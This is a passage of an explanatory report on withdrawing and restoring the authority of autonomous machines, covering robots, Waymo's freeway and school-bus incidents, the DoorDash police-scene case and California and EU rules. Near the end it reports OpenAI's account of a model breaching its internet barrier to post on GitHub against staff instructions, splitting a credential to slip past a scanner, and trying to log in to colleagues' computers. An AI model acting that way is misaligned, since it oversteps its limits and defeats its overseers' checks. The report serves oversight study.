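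No new version seems to be public. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* still described the update as upcoming. Three months later, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new military command for drones and robots without mentioning a revised directive. The omission is weak evidence, because the article is about something else. The Pentagon may also have issued a new version without releasing it. It approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

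It is therefore impossible to say what a new text changes. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and for an annual review of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although all Pentagon directives already needed a review every ten years. The White House also wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. It does not say whether that ability must remain when the link to the system is lost.

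Some proposals for the update concern which machines the limits apply to. CSIS argues that the definition should cover the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons, not just the drone. This matters for time and area limits because a limit stored in one drone does not stop the software from sending another. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

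In March, three months before the memorandum, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. It noted that the Pentagon had in February rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons. The targeting doctrine approved the following month gives that view some support. NDTV reports that it envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

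The doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice, so both statements may be true. But the change would put the supervisor on the loop, where the weapon acts unless she stops it. If she then lost the link, only the limits in the weapon's own software would constrain it. Under the 2023 text, it should end an engagement that it could not keep within those limits.

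## Withdrawing authority from one machine or a fleet

Limits set before a trip sometimes prove too loose. Suppose the waterworks robot has now interrupted three inspections halfway through to go and charge, and the third time it stopped in the goods lift with the doors open. The supervisor could take away only its right to leave for the dock without asking, or all its authority until someone has found the fault. Either would be a revocation, which withdraws some or all of a machine's authority so that the machine can no longer use it.

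Stopping a robot ends its current movement, but the robot still has its task list, its credentials (the digital keys that let it open doors, call lifts and send requests to other machines), and any work it has started elsewhere. When it starts again, it has the same authority as before.

### The order of revocation

The order below is based on the dangers involved rather than on an experiment. The last column lists evidence from sources other than the robot, because the supervisor has to confirm each result separately.

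| Step | At the waterworks | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make its motion safe | It backs out of the lift and halts beside the wall | A fixed camera shows it standing still |
| Clear its queued tasks | The valve house trip and the night patrol disappear | The dispatch server lists no jobs for it |
| Cancel its credentials | Its keys to the doors, the lift and the pump controls stop working | A test call with its key does not bring the lift |
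| Stop the work it has started elsewhere | A pump that it sped up for a test returns to normal speed | The pump's own speed meter |
| Block automatic resumption | A full battery no longer sends it back to pump ten | The scheduler lists it as out of service |

The supervisor deals with motion first because a moving robot can injure someone while she works through menus. The robot may have to move a little further to be safe, as it does in the lift. If she cancelled its credentials first, it might lose its key to the lift while still inside.

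A supervisor should clear the robot's task queue before cancelling its credentials. Without credentials, the robot will fail at its next task, and some dispatch software responds by retrying the task or giving it to another robot. But if an intruder controls the robot, it may ignore orders to park or drop its tasks, so she should cancel its credentials at once, even though it may get stuck somewhere inconvenient.

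Automatic resumption is easy to overlook because it's normally useful. After a crash, the software restarts, reloads its saved tasks and carries on without anyone having to go to the robot. But if a supervisor has revoked the robot's authority, a restart can undo the revocation by resuming the old tasks. The revocation should therefore be recorded on both the dispatch server and the separate controller that enforces the robot's limits, where restarting the planning software can't erase it.

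Even a partial revocation needs most of these steps. If the supervisor removes only the robot's right to leave for the dock, the robot may still make a return trip that is already queued. She also has to decide what the robot should do if its charge falls to 5 percent and nobody answers its request to leave.

### Why an acknowledged stop may leave work running

A robot can correctly report that it has stopped while another machine continues its job. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example from military logistics. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent that had taken over part of the job keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

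Robots can delegate work in the same way. Suppose the waterworks robot asks the pump controller to run pump three at full speed for an hour so that it can measure the vibration. The supervisor stops the robot after ten minutes. Its wheels and arm are still, and her screen correctly shows "stopped". But pump three runs at full speed for another 50 minutes, because the pump controller checked the robot's credentials only when it accepted the request.

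Delegated programs may also have their own credentials. If the robot gives a lift-booking program a pass valid for an hour and the supervisor revokes the robot's authority a minute later, the program can keep booking lifts for another 59 minutes, because cancelling the robot's key does not cancel the pass.

Designers can avoid this by making every delegated job depend on the authority of the robot that started it. The job carries the robot's identifier, and the controller doing the work checks every few seconds whether that robot still has its authority. The dispatch server also needs a list of every job the robot has started, so that the supervisor can find and cancel them.

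Cancelling a delegated job can be dangerous too. Suppose a robot has requested a new speed for a pump that is supplying half a town while the neighbouring pump is under repair. Switching off the working pump would cut the water, so cancelling the job should return it to its earlier speed. Somebody has to work out beforehand what cancelling should do for each kind of job that a robot can start on another machine.

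Eurasia Review's article argues that evidence of a revocation should come from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and that the supervised system must not be able to alter it. If this evidence is missing, the article recommends reducing the machine's permissions rather than assuming that nothing is wrong. It offers no measurements, but the robot's misleading status line in the valve house illustrates the risk.

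### Two hundred robots and a 15-minute check

A delay that hardly matters for one robot can let a fleet start many tasks after its authority is revoked. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, and each starts four tasks an hour. Every robot checks every 15 minutes whether its credentials are still valid, and the checks are spread evenly over time. At noon the warehouse revokes the whole fleet's authority.

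A robot that checks just after noon takes no more tasks, while one that checked just before noon carries on until almost 12:15. The average delay is 7.5 minutes, or one eighth of an hour, so the number of tasks that start after the revocation is about

200 × 4 × 1/8 = 100

About 56 of the tasks start in the first five minutes, when most of the robots are still working. If all the robots checked together every quarter hour, the number of tasks started would depend on when the revocation happened. A revocation at 12:01 would let about 187 tasks start, while one at 12:14 would let about 13 start.

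These figures cover only new tasks. If each task takes ten minutes, about 133 are already under way at noon. A check on new tasks won't stop them, so the warehouse needs a separate order to do that.

| When a robot checks | Tasks started after revocation, on average | Longest delay | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | 100 | 15 minutes | 800 |
| Every 5 minutes | 33 | 5 minutes | 2,400 |
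| Every minute | 7 | 1 minute | 12,000 |
| Before each task | 0 | None | 800 |

In this example, checking before each task takes no more messages than checking every 15 minutes, but no robot can start a task while the network or the credential server is down. A ten-minute failure would hold up about 133 tasks. With a check every 15 minutes, the same failure would hold up about 44, because a robot has to wait only if its check falls within those ten minutes.

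Designers could instead let robots keep working when they can't reach the server. A robot whose authority has been revoked would then keep working during a network outage, and an attacker could cause an outage on purpose.

It is better to send the revocation to every robot at once and keep the 15-minute check for those that miss it. If the message reaches 190 robots within a second, the other ten start about five tasks in total before their checks stop them. The check limits the damage from a lost message, much as an expiring permission to move limits the damage when a robot loses its radio link. A robot can carry empty boxes on a credential that is ten minutes old, but before a dangerous task, such as lifting a load over a walkway, it should check again and wait if it gets no answer.

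Average response time is a poor measure of safety if one late task could kill someone. Eurasia Review's article makes this general point and recommends that organisations measure how long they take to withdraw authority across a whole deployment. For the warehouse, that means recording when the last robot stopped, even if it was the one behind the steel shelving with no signal.

Stopping the whole fleet at once will leave some robots blocking aisles, lifts and fire doors. Unless the robots themselves are the danger, supervisors should immediately forbid new tasks and send each robot somewhere it can park.

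### Who may revoke what

A mistaken revocation does more harm the more machines it covers. But if only a senior manager can revoke authority, she may be asleep when it is needed. It makes sense to let several people revoke authority, and to base the number of machines each person can cover on what she can know.

| Who | What she knows best | What she should be able to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | What her machines are doing now | All authority of the machines assigned to her |
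| Shift manager | Which machines and jobs depend on one another | The authority of every machine on the site |
| Safety officer | Accidents and near misses over several months | A type of task, or access to an area, until she has investigated |
| Manufacturer's engineer | Faults that recur at several customers' sites | A faulty function on every machine that has it |
| Police officer or firefighter | The danger in front of her | Movement of a nearby machine, and access to an area |
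| Regulator | Failures that the company has not corrected | Permission to operate, in whole or in part |

The supervisor should be able to revoke authority without asking anyone. In the warehouse, another 13 tasks would start during each minute spent finding a colleague to approve a fleet-wide order. The safety officer needs her own power to revoke it because the shift manager may be reluctant to interrupt work that has to be finished. If they disagree, the stricter order should stand until they have talked. Otherwise the shift manager could restore authority that the safety officer had withdrawn.

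The manufacturer's engineers may be the only people who can see that the same fault has appeared in five cities, but they don't know that one robot is carrying a bottle of chlorine and another is holding a door for a stretcher. So they should withdraw the robots' authority to start the faulty function and let each site bring its own robots to a stop. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's credentials could also stop every customer's machines, which is a good reason to require two people to approve a worldwide order.

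These powers are of little use if the organisation can't operate without the machines. A hospital that can deliver medicine only by robot will hesitate to revoke the robots' authority, even if its procedures require it. Eurasia Review's article recommends that operators practise running essential functions without the system.

### A delivery robot at a police scene

Police and firefighters are the least likely people on this list to have a working control. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove towards them. *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025) lists a top speed of 20 miles an hour (32 kilometres an hour), a height of 5 feet and a weight of 350 pounds (159 kilograms), so an officer could not easily carry the robot away.

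According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, officers told the robot to turn round, but it did not respond and kept moving towards the restricted area. VICE adds that they repeated the order several times and that the robot stayed even when they set off a stun grenade. They eventually had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove it by truck.

DoorDash, however, said in a statement quoted by FindLaw that the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the police managed the scene. Both versions may be true if the robot drove on for a while and then stopped. The two reports that it drove on rely on the same local television station, so they are not independent.

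Even on DoorDash's account, the robot did not leave as the police wanted. Waiting is a reasonable safe state for a robot that meets an obstacle, but a poor one where officers expect gunfire. According to FindLaw, DoorDash staff can respond remotely if a robot gets confused or makes a mistake. A robot that is waiting as designed may not trigger that response. The police knew about the danger and could legally clear the street, but DoorDash controlled the robot.

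Something similar happened in Hollywood in April 2026. Futurism describes a video of two delivery robots beside a police incident. One backed away after half a minute, but the other stayed less than a foot away and left only after a man had been wheeled off on a stretcher, about three minutes later. It is unclear why it stayed.

A phone number on the robot's side would help if somebody answered quickly. A stop button would work faster, but a heavy robot with its brakes locked is still an obstacle, so officers would also need a way to release the wheels and push it. Passers-by could misuse both controls, but this would usually only delay a delivery, provided that neither control lets anyone give the robot a new destination.

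### Waymo's freeway restrictions in November 2026

Highway patrol officers were in a similar position with a larger, much faster machine on 6 November 2026. They were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a driverless Waymo tried to pass their cars. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a weak source, reports that several officers had to block its path and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

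On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because Waymos had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

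Accounts of the latest entries conflict. A DMV spokesman quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* said that three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places that incident near Burlingame in the previous week, which would mean 9 November or later. AutoSpies' summary of Waymo's recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Either the Burlingame incident happened on 9 November, or there were three entries on both 5 and 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* also differs, describing the three Burlingame entries as separate occasions.

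Waymo may have decided to narrow its freeway driving on 6 November, which would explain the break in the count that day, three days before the last entries. But The Straits Times and CBS News mention no such decision, and the earlier restriction the DMV referred to followed incidents in May. The date of the state's order, 11 November, is not in dispute.

The spring incidents show how a narrow restriction can fail. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists one entry into a freeway construction zone on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then replaced the restriction with measures such as keeping its cars out of construction zones marked on its maps. Seven more entries followed on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise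 the construction zone, or both.

When a machine can't reliably recognise a dangerous situation, it is safer to withdraw its authority over a wider category that it can recognise. For example, a rule against entering mapped construction zones works only if the map is up to date, and workers can close a lane in an evening. Banning the machine from all freeways requires only a freeway map, which seldom changes, but it also rules out many trips the machine could have made safely.

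Waymo went further than California required and also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets, more than half a million trips a week, continued as before. California had responded much more broadly to Cruise's 2023 crash, suspending the company's driverless permits altogether.

It is unclear whether the freeway ban makes travel safer overall. According to The Straits Times, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and a taxi that avoids the freeway meets more pedestrians and junctions. But for road workers, the ban removes a car that might otherwise have driven through the cones at speed.

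A regulator's revocation is also slow and indirect. The DMV can change a permit within days, but Waymo has to change where the cars go. A car in the middle lane when its permission ends can't stop there and has to leave at the next safe exit, so the company needs to plan how cars will exit before any order arrives.

### California's emergency rules

In April 2026, California adopted rules that give emergency services a faster way to reach autonomous vehicle companies. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also geofence an area by sending an electronic message that marks its boundary, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations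 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* specifies that cars inside must leave and no others may enter during the incident. A company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

A thirty-second wait would be much better than the 53 minutes San Francisco spent on hold during the blackout, but the person who answers also needs the authority to order the car moved.

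Two minutes is quick for a fleet, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time, so several cars could enter the area after an official has marked it. That delay is a long time for an officer standing in the road, who still needs to be able to stop the car in front of them. Waymo's recall over officers' hand signals suggests that officers can't always do so.

The rules leave several decisions to the company. It has to confirm within those two minutes that the message comes from a real official, since a fake one could empty a neighbourhood of taxis. It also has to choose exit routes that keep forty cars off the street the fire engines are using. If the only way out crosses a fire hose or a crowd, the company should probably keep the car where it is and tell the officials why, even though the rules require it to leave.

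### The duties in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The interruption must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which matters for a robot that would fall over or drop its load if its power were cut.

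Article 14 sets no deadline for the system to halt, and it does not mention jobs the system has started on other machines. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The waterworks would therefore have to choose who may press the button, train them, and make sure somebody with that power is on duty at night.

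These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A robot that only photographs pumps may be outside both groups, so the waterworks should not assume that Article 14 protects it.

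Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies sooner, from 20 January 2027, and deals more directly with mobile robots. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely. This information must show the person fully and accurately what the machine is doing and alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

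Through this function, the supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. She can therefore use it to begin revoking the robot's authority, but not to reassign the robot. An order to inspect the valve house would have to go through the robot's ordinary task software. The regulation does not set out how to clear queues, cancel credentials or end delegated jobs, and it does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, so the company running the machines has to decide these matters.

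The waterworks also has to look after its older machines, because the new requirements cover only machinery that comes onto the market or into use from that date. If it bought its robot in 2025, the regulation does not require the maker to add a supervisory function.

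## Testing the controls and restoring authority

The waterworks robot has spent a week at its dock with no authority to do anything. An engineer thinks it kept leaving inspections because its battery gauge read too low while the arm was moving, so the software registered 25 percent when nearly 40 was left. He has corrected the gauge and wants the robot back at work. Before the supervisor agrees, she needs to know whether the robot will now carry out its assignments, and whether she would notice in time to intervene if it didn't.

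Pressing the stop button on a parked robot is not enough to test whether a supervisor can regain control of one that has acted on its own. In the Toulouse experiment, the joystick and display both worked and the participants had practised the correct response, yet most of them fought the robot for control. Testing the joystick, the display and the operator separately would have missed this.

### A drill for person and machine together

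The supervisor knows that drills happen about twice a month, but not when. One Thursday afternoon, she is helping another robot past a blocked corridor when a tester feeds the inspection robot a false battery reading. The robot leaves pump six and heads for its dock. The tester has also degraded the radio link, so one message in five is lost and the rest arrive half a second late. The supervisor now has to complete every step of regaining control, as she would in a real incident.

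The tester runs the drill unannounced, over a degraded link, while the supervisor has other work to do. If the supervisor knew about the drill, she would already be watching the robot. With a perfect link, she wouldn't learn what happens when her first order goes missing, and with no other work, she would notice the problem sooner than on a normal day. A colleague stands near the robot with a stop control that doesn't use the degraded link, and the tester ends the drill at once if a real alarm sounds.

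In some drills, the robot should have a good reason to leave. If stopping it is always correct, supervisors will learn to stop it on sight, which shortens their response times but strands robots that should have been allowed to continue. The tester should therefore count needless stops as well as slow ones.

| Measure | How to take it | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the robot's change of course to the supervisor's first remark or action about it | Treating a glance at the right icon as noticing |
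| Time to effective stop | From the change of course until a fixed camera shows the robot at rest | Stopping the clock when the robot acknowledges the order |
| Share of orders correctly followed | Orders that had the intended effect, divided by all orders sent | Leaving out orders that never arrived |
| Actions completed after revocation | A count on every machine where the robot can start a job | Counting only the robot's own movements |

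The average response time across drills can be misleading. If the supervisor stops the robot after about 8 seconds in nine drills and after 95 seconds in the tenth, the average is 16.7 seconds, which is far from all ten times. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 190 metres in the slowest drill. That drill deserves most of the attention afterwards, particularly if the cause of the delay will happen again, such as a phone call.

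### What a clean record proves

If the robot and supervisor get through every drill without a failure, the failure rate may still be well above zero. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one drill. If the drills are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

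For 300 drills, this gives about 1 percent. A pair with a higher failure rate would complete all 300 without a failure less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 drills are too few to show it.

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With a single failure, the waterworks would need more drills, about 475, to get the bound down to 1 percent.

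At two drills a month, 300 drills would take twelve and a half years. The waterworks can test the robot alone much more often, at night or in simulation, but it will still have little evidence about the supervisor's part. A 1 percent failure rate may not be low enough either. A robot that leaves an inspection four times a day and fails 1 percent of the time fails about once every 25 days. That may be tolerable if the result is a late pump reading, but not if the robot stops in a fire door.

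The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated drills aren't. By the third time the robot leaves pump six on a Thursday afternoon, the supervisor expects it. Software can be even more repetitive. Nearly all of Pakdamansavoji's unchanged reruns gave identical results, so running one simulation 300 times may provide no more evidence than running it once.

Statisticians can correct for this roughly. If a tester repeats each situation *m* times and the results within a situation have a correlation of *r*, then *n* drills are worth about

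*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Take ten situations with 30 repeats each. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 drills are worth 44, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to nearly 7. If the situation decides the result completely, they are worth ten, and the bound is 26 percent. A clean record offers no way to estimate *r*, because every result is the same. It is safer to vary the pump, the hour, the fault in the link, the supervisor on duty and whatever is distracting her.

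### What the log must hold

In this invented example, the combined log from the afternoon conflicts with the supervisor's account. She remembers ordering the robot to hold while it was still in the corridor, and she thinks it ignored her and drove into the goods lift.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Robot | Mode changed from inspection to return. Reason: battery 25%. Software release 4.2.1 |
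| 14:03:40 | Console | Sent order 118: hold |
| 14:03:52 | Robot | Received order 118. Position: goods lift |
| 14:03:53 | Robot | Mode changed from return to hold |
| 14:08:53 | Lift | Doors open for five minutes |

The robot obeyed the order, but received it 12 seconds after the supervisor sent it. An investigator who read only the console's entries might conclude that the robot had disobeyed, or, from the robot's entries alone, that the supervisor had deliberately parked it in the lift. Investigators need the times at which orders were sent and received, recorded on clocks that agree to within about a second. The engineer's new battery gauge does not address late orders.

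The log should also include every change of mode, who or what caused it, and the machine's stated reason, next to the raw measurements. In this case, the battery's voltage would have shown that "25%" was wrong. The log needs a copy on another computer because records kept only on the robot could be lost if it falls into a water tank.

The software version has to identify the exact release. In its account of the remote agent's mistaken answer in Austin, the NTSB identifies the car's software only as Waymo's 5th-generation system. That description is too broad because Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in one release of that generation and corrected it in another.

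### School buses after the remedy

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the fault first appeared in software released on 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

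A change to one function had therefore made another one dangerous. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that if such behaviour was new, Waymo's record of safe miles came from different software and did not predict it. Drills run before an update also tested different software, so the supervisor can't simply carry on counting towards 300 afterwards.

Waymo installed the correction car by car between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo said that updates were in place. The cars involved may not have received the correction yet, so these violations don't prove that it failed. Later violations are harder to explain this way. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports a 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, and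 School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, puts the total at 23.

Waymo may have fixed one cause and left others. Its recall report links 12 citations to the August fault, but the district had documented 19 violations by late November. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which suggests at least one came before the August release. Correcting the car's own reasoning also would not stop a remote agent from giving it a wrong answer.

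In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a car park with seven school buses of different makes, all lent by the district. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe around buses. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the test would have produced 240 encounters, and cars that failed once in 300 encounters would have had about a 45 percent chance of passing all of them. The car park also lacked the traffic of a five-lane road.

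Nobody had withdrawn Waymo's authority to operate, so there was none to restore. The district had demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. Koopman's rough estimate, by contrast, is that they were perhaps ten times worse. Both claims are hard to check without the number of encounters between the cars and school buses.

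Waymo's safety record is a respectable argument for leaving the cars on the road. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* cites Waymo's figure of 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and notes that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Nobody was hurt in the bus incidents. But a good average across all driving can hide a bad record in one situation, and the district wanted the cars withdrawn only during the hours when that situation arose.

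In November 2026, a year after the correction, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the correction. Only about five of the 24 incidents in Austin came after it, so NHTSA must be counting later cases, cases from other cities or a narrower group of incidents. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency also wants to identify what caused the incidents after the correction.

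Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026, which could be strong evidence of improvement. In the autumn of 2025, its cars averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to a letter from Austin ISD, the school district. At that rate, about 30 more would be expected over some 20 school weeks. If there were none, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about one violation every seven weeks. This calculation works only if the cars still meet as many buses and the district still issues citations in the same way. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

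### How OpenAI restored access to a model

OpenAI withdrew authority from a software agent, rather than a robot, and later gave some of it back. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can pursue one task for hours or days. During limited internal use, staff told it to post some results only on the company's Slack, a messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that cut it off from the internet, then posted on GitHub.

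In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them later, so the scanner never checked the complete credential. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself. Similarly, a robot can combine two permitted movements to turn a valve it isn't allowed to turn.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until a user reviews it. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. They caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computers.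 OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The order of events is sensible, but the evidence is hard to weigh because OpenAI was judging its own model and does not say how many replays it ran or how many attempts the monitor caught or missed. The company acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an incident may therefore mean only that the model never tried anything, which would leave the monitor untested. OpenAI has also been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which is a reason to run the replays again after each adjustment.

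Replaying a robot's incident is harder still. An engineer can feed the recorded camera images and battery readings into the corrected software and see what commands it would have issued. But once the new software turns left where the old software turned right, the recording no longer matches what the robot would see, and the engineer needs a simulator or the real basement to continue the test.

### Regained trust and demonstrated safety

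A supervisor may also want the robot to regain her trust, which is separate from passing tests. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) had 30 people lead a simulated rescue team with two software robots. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but was supposed to ask before using HelperBot. About four minutes in, RescueBot took HelperBot without asking.

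Afterwards, RescueBot promised all the participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also gave up some autonomy. It recommended actions to these participants instead of announcing them, and they got a button to bar it from calling on HelperBot. Kroon measured trust with a 14-item questionnaire two minutes into the mission, just after the breach, and at the end.

| Average trust score | Before the breach | After the breach | At the end |
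|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups after the attempted repair. The final drop was larger with reduced autonomy, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread is consistent with an effect anywhere from a further loss of 13 points to a gain of 4.

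Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of the breach, and that it hurt trust by adding to their workload. The workload explanation fits the data poorly. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and among people with the button, those who reported a higher workload tended to recover more trust. There are also simpler reasons for the decline. The simulation slowed badly as the mission went on, and participants complained that they couldn't follow the robots' messages in the chat window. Every group received a promise, so the experiment can't show whether the promise helped. Kroon also recruited from his own social circle, and some participants didn't mind the breach.

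Nine of the 15 people with the button used it to block RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, and eight of those nine later removed the block at least once. They could base these decisions only on their impression of how the mission was going, as they had no test results.

None of the scores measures whether RescueBot would overstep again. A promise could raise trust without any change to the software, and trust could keep falling even when barring the robot's requests prevents another breach. High trust can also do harm, because a supervisor who feels sure of a robot will probably monitor it less. Asking her after each drill how much she trusts the robot is still useful. If her answer differs greatly from what the drills show, she needs to see the results before the robot goes back to work.

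### Conditions for giving authority back

The supervisor can ask for four things before the waterworks robot leaves an inspection without her approval again.

The engineer has to find the cause of every incident. The faulty gauge explains the three early departures, but the robot stopped in the lift because of a late order. He should also be able to reproduce the fault by reinstalling the old gauge software and running the arm. If the robot doesn't leave early, the defect he found probably didn't cause the early departures.

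He then has to test the remedy on the original case, at pump nine with the arm moving and the battery at 40 percent, and on variants. These should include other pumps, a cold battery, and a battery that really is low, since the robot must still leave when it needs to. For the late order, he might make the robot hold only where it can wait safely, and test this with orders that arrive in the lift, in a doorway and on a ramp.

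The robot should get its authority back in stages, starting with an empty task list so that it doesn't carry out last week's orders. At first, it must request permission before each departure, and the supervisor compares its requests with the actual battery charge. After 100 departures, it may leave by itself during the day, when somebody is in the pump hall. After another 100, it may also leave by itself at night. At four departures a day, each stage takes 25 days. The stages are this long because a wrong diagnosis may come to light only once the robot is back at work, as Waymo found when it eased its freeway restrictions in the spring.

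The last condition is a trigger, agreed in advance, for withdrawing the authority again. Austin and Waymo had no such agreement, so they argued about withdrawal while the violations continued. Koopman proposes a system like the points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated dangerous driving would force a company to suspend operations or avoid driving in certain conditions.

The number of needless departures required to withdraw authority matters. Suppose the waterworks can tolerate a needless departure in 1 percent of cases but not in 5 percent. If one needless departure in 100 cases were enough, a robot with the acceptable 1 percent rate would lose its authority 63 percent of the time. If three were required, that robot would lose its authority about 8 percent of the time, and a robot with a 5 percent rate would lose it 88 percent of the time. For anything that could trap or injure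 a person, such as stopping in a fire door, one case should be enough, and the software should withdraw authority without waiting for a meeting.
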